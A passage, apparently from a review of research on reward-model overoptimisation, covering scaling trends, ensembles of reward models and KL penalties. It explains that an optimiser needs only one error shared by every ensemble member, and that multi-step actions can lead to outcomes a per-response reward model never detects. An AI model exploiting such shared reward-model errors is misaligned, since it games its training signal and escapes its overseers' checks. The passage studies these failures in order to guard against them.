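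Some trends with scale are encouraging. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models withstood more optimisation, and a larger language model didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models still helped when each member was nearly as large as the language model it scored. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds still differed on which responses were best at every size tested, so scale alone didn't resolve the ambiguity in the preference data.

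The finding that ensembles share errors is more likely to carry over to frontier models than any particular success rate. To exploit an ensemble, an optimiser needs only one serious error that every member shares, and a more capable system can search through more responses to find it. Frontier models also take long sequences of actions, whereas most of these experiments scored a single piece of text. An action that looks ordinary by itself can contribute to an unusual outcome, and a reward model that scores responses one at a time may never detect that outcome.

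The textbook's account of common practice does not show whether any frontier developer trains with an explicit distribution over objectives. According to the textbook, many alternatives to the KL penalty appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. A KL penalty can make a model behave cautiously by keeping it close to its earlier behaviour, even if the reward model assigns a mistaken score with complete certainty.
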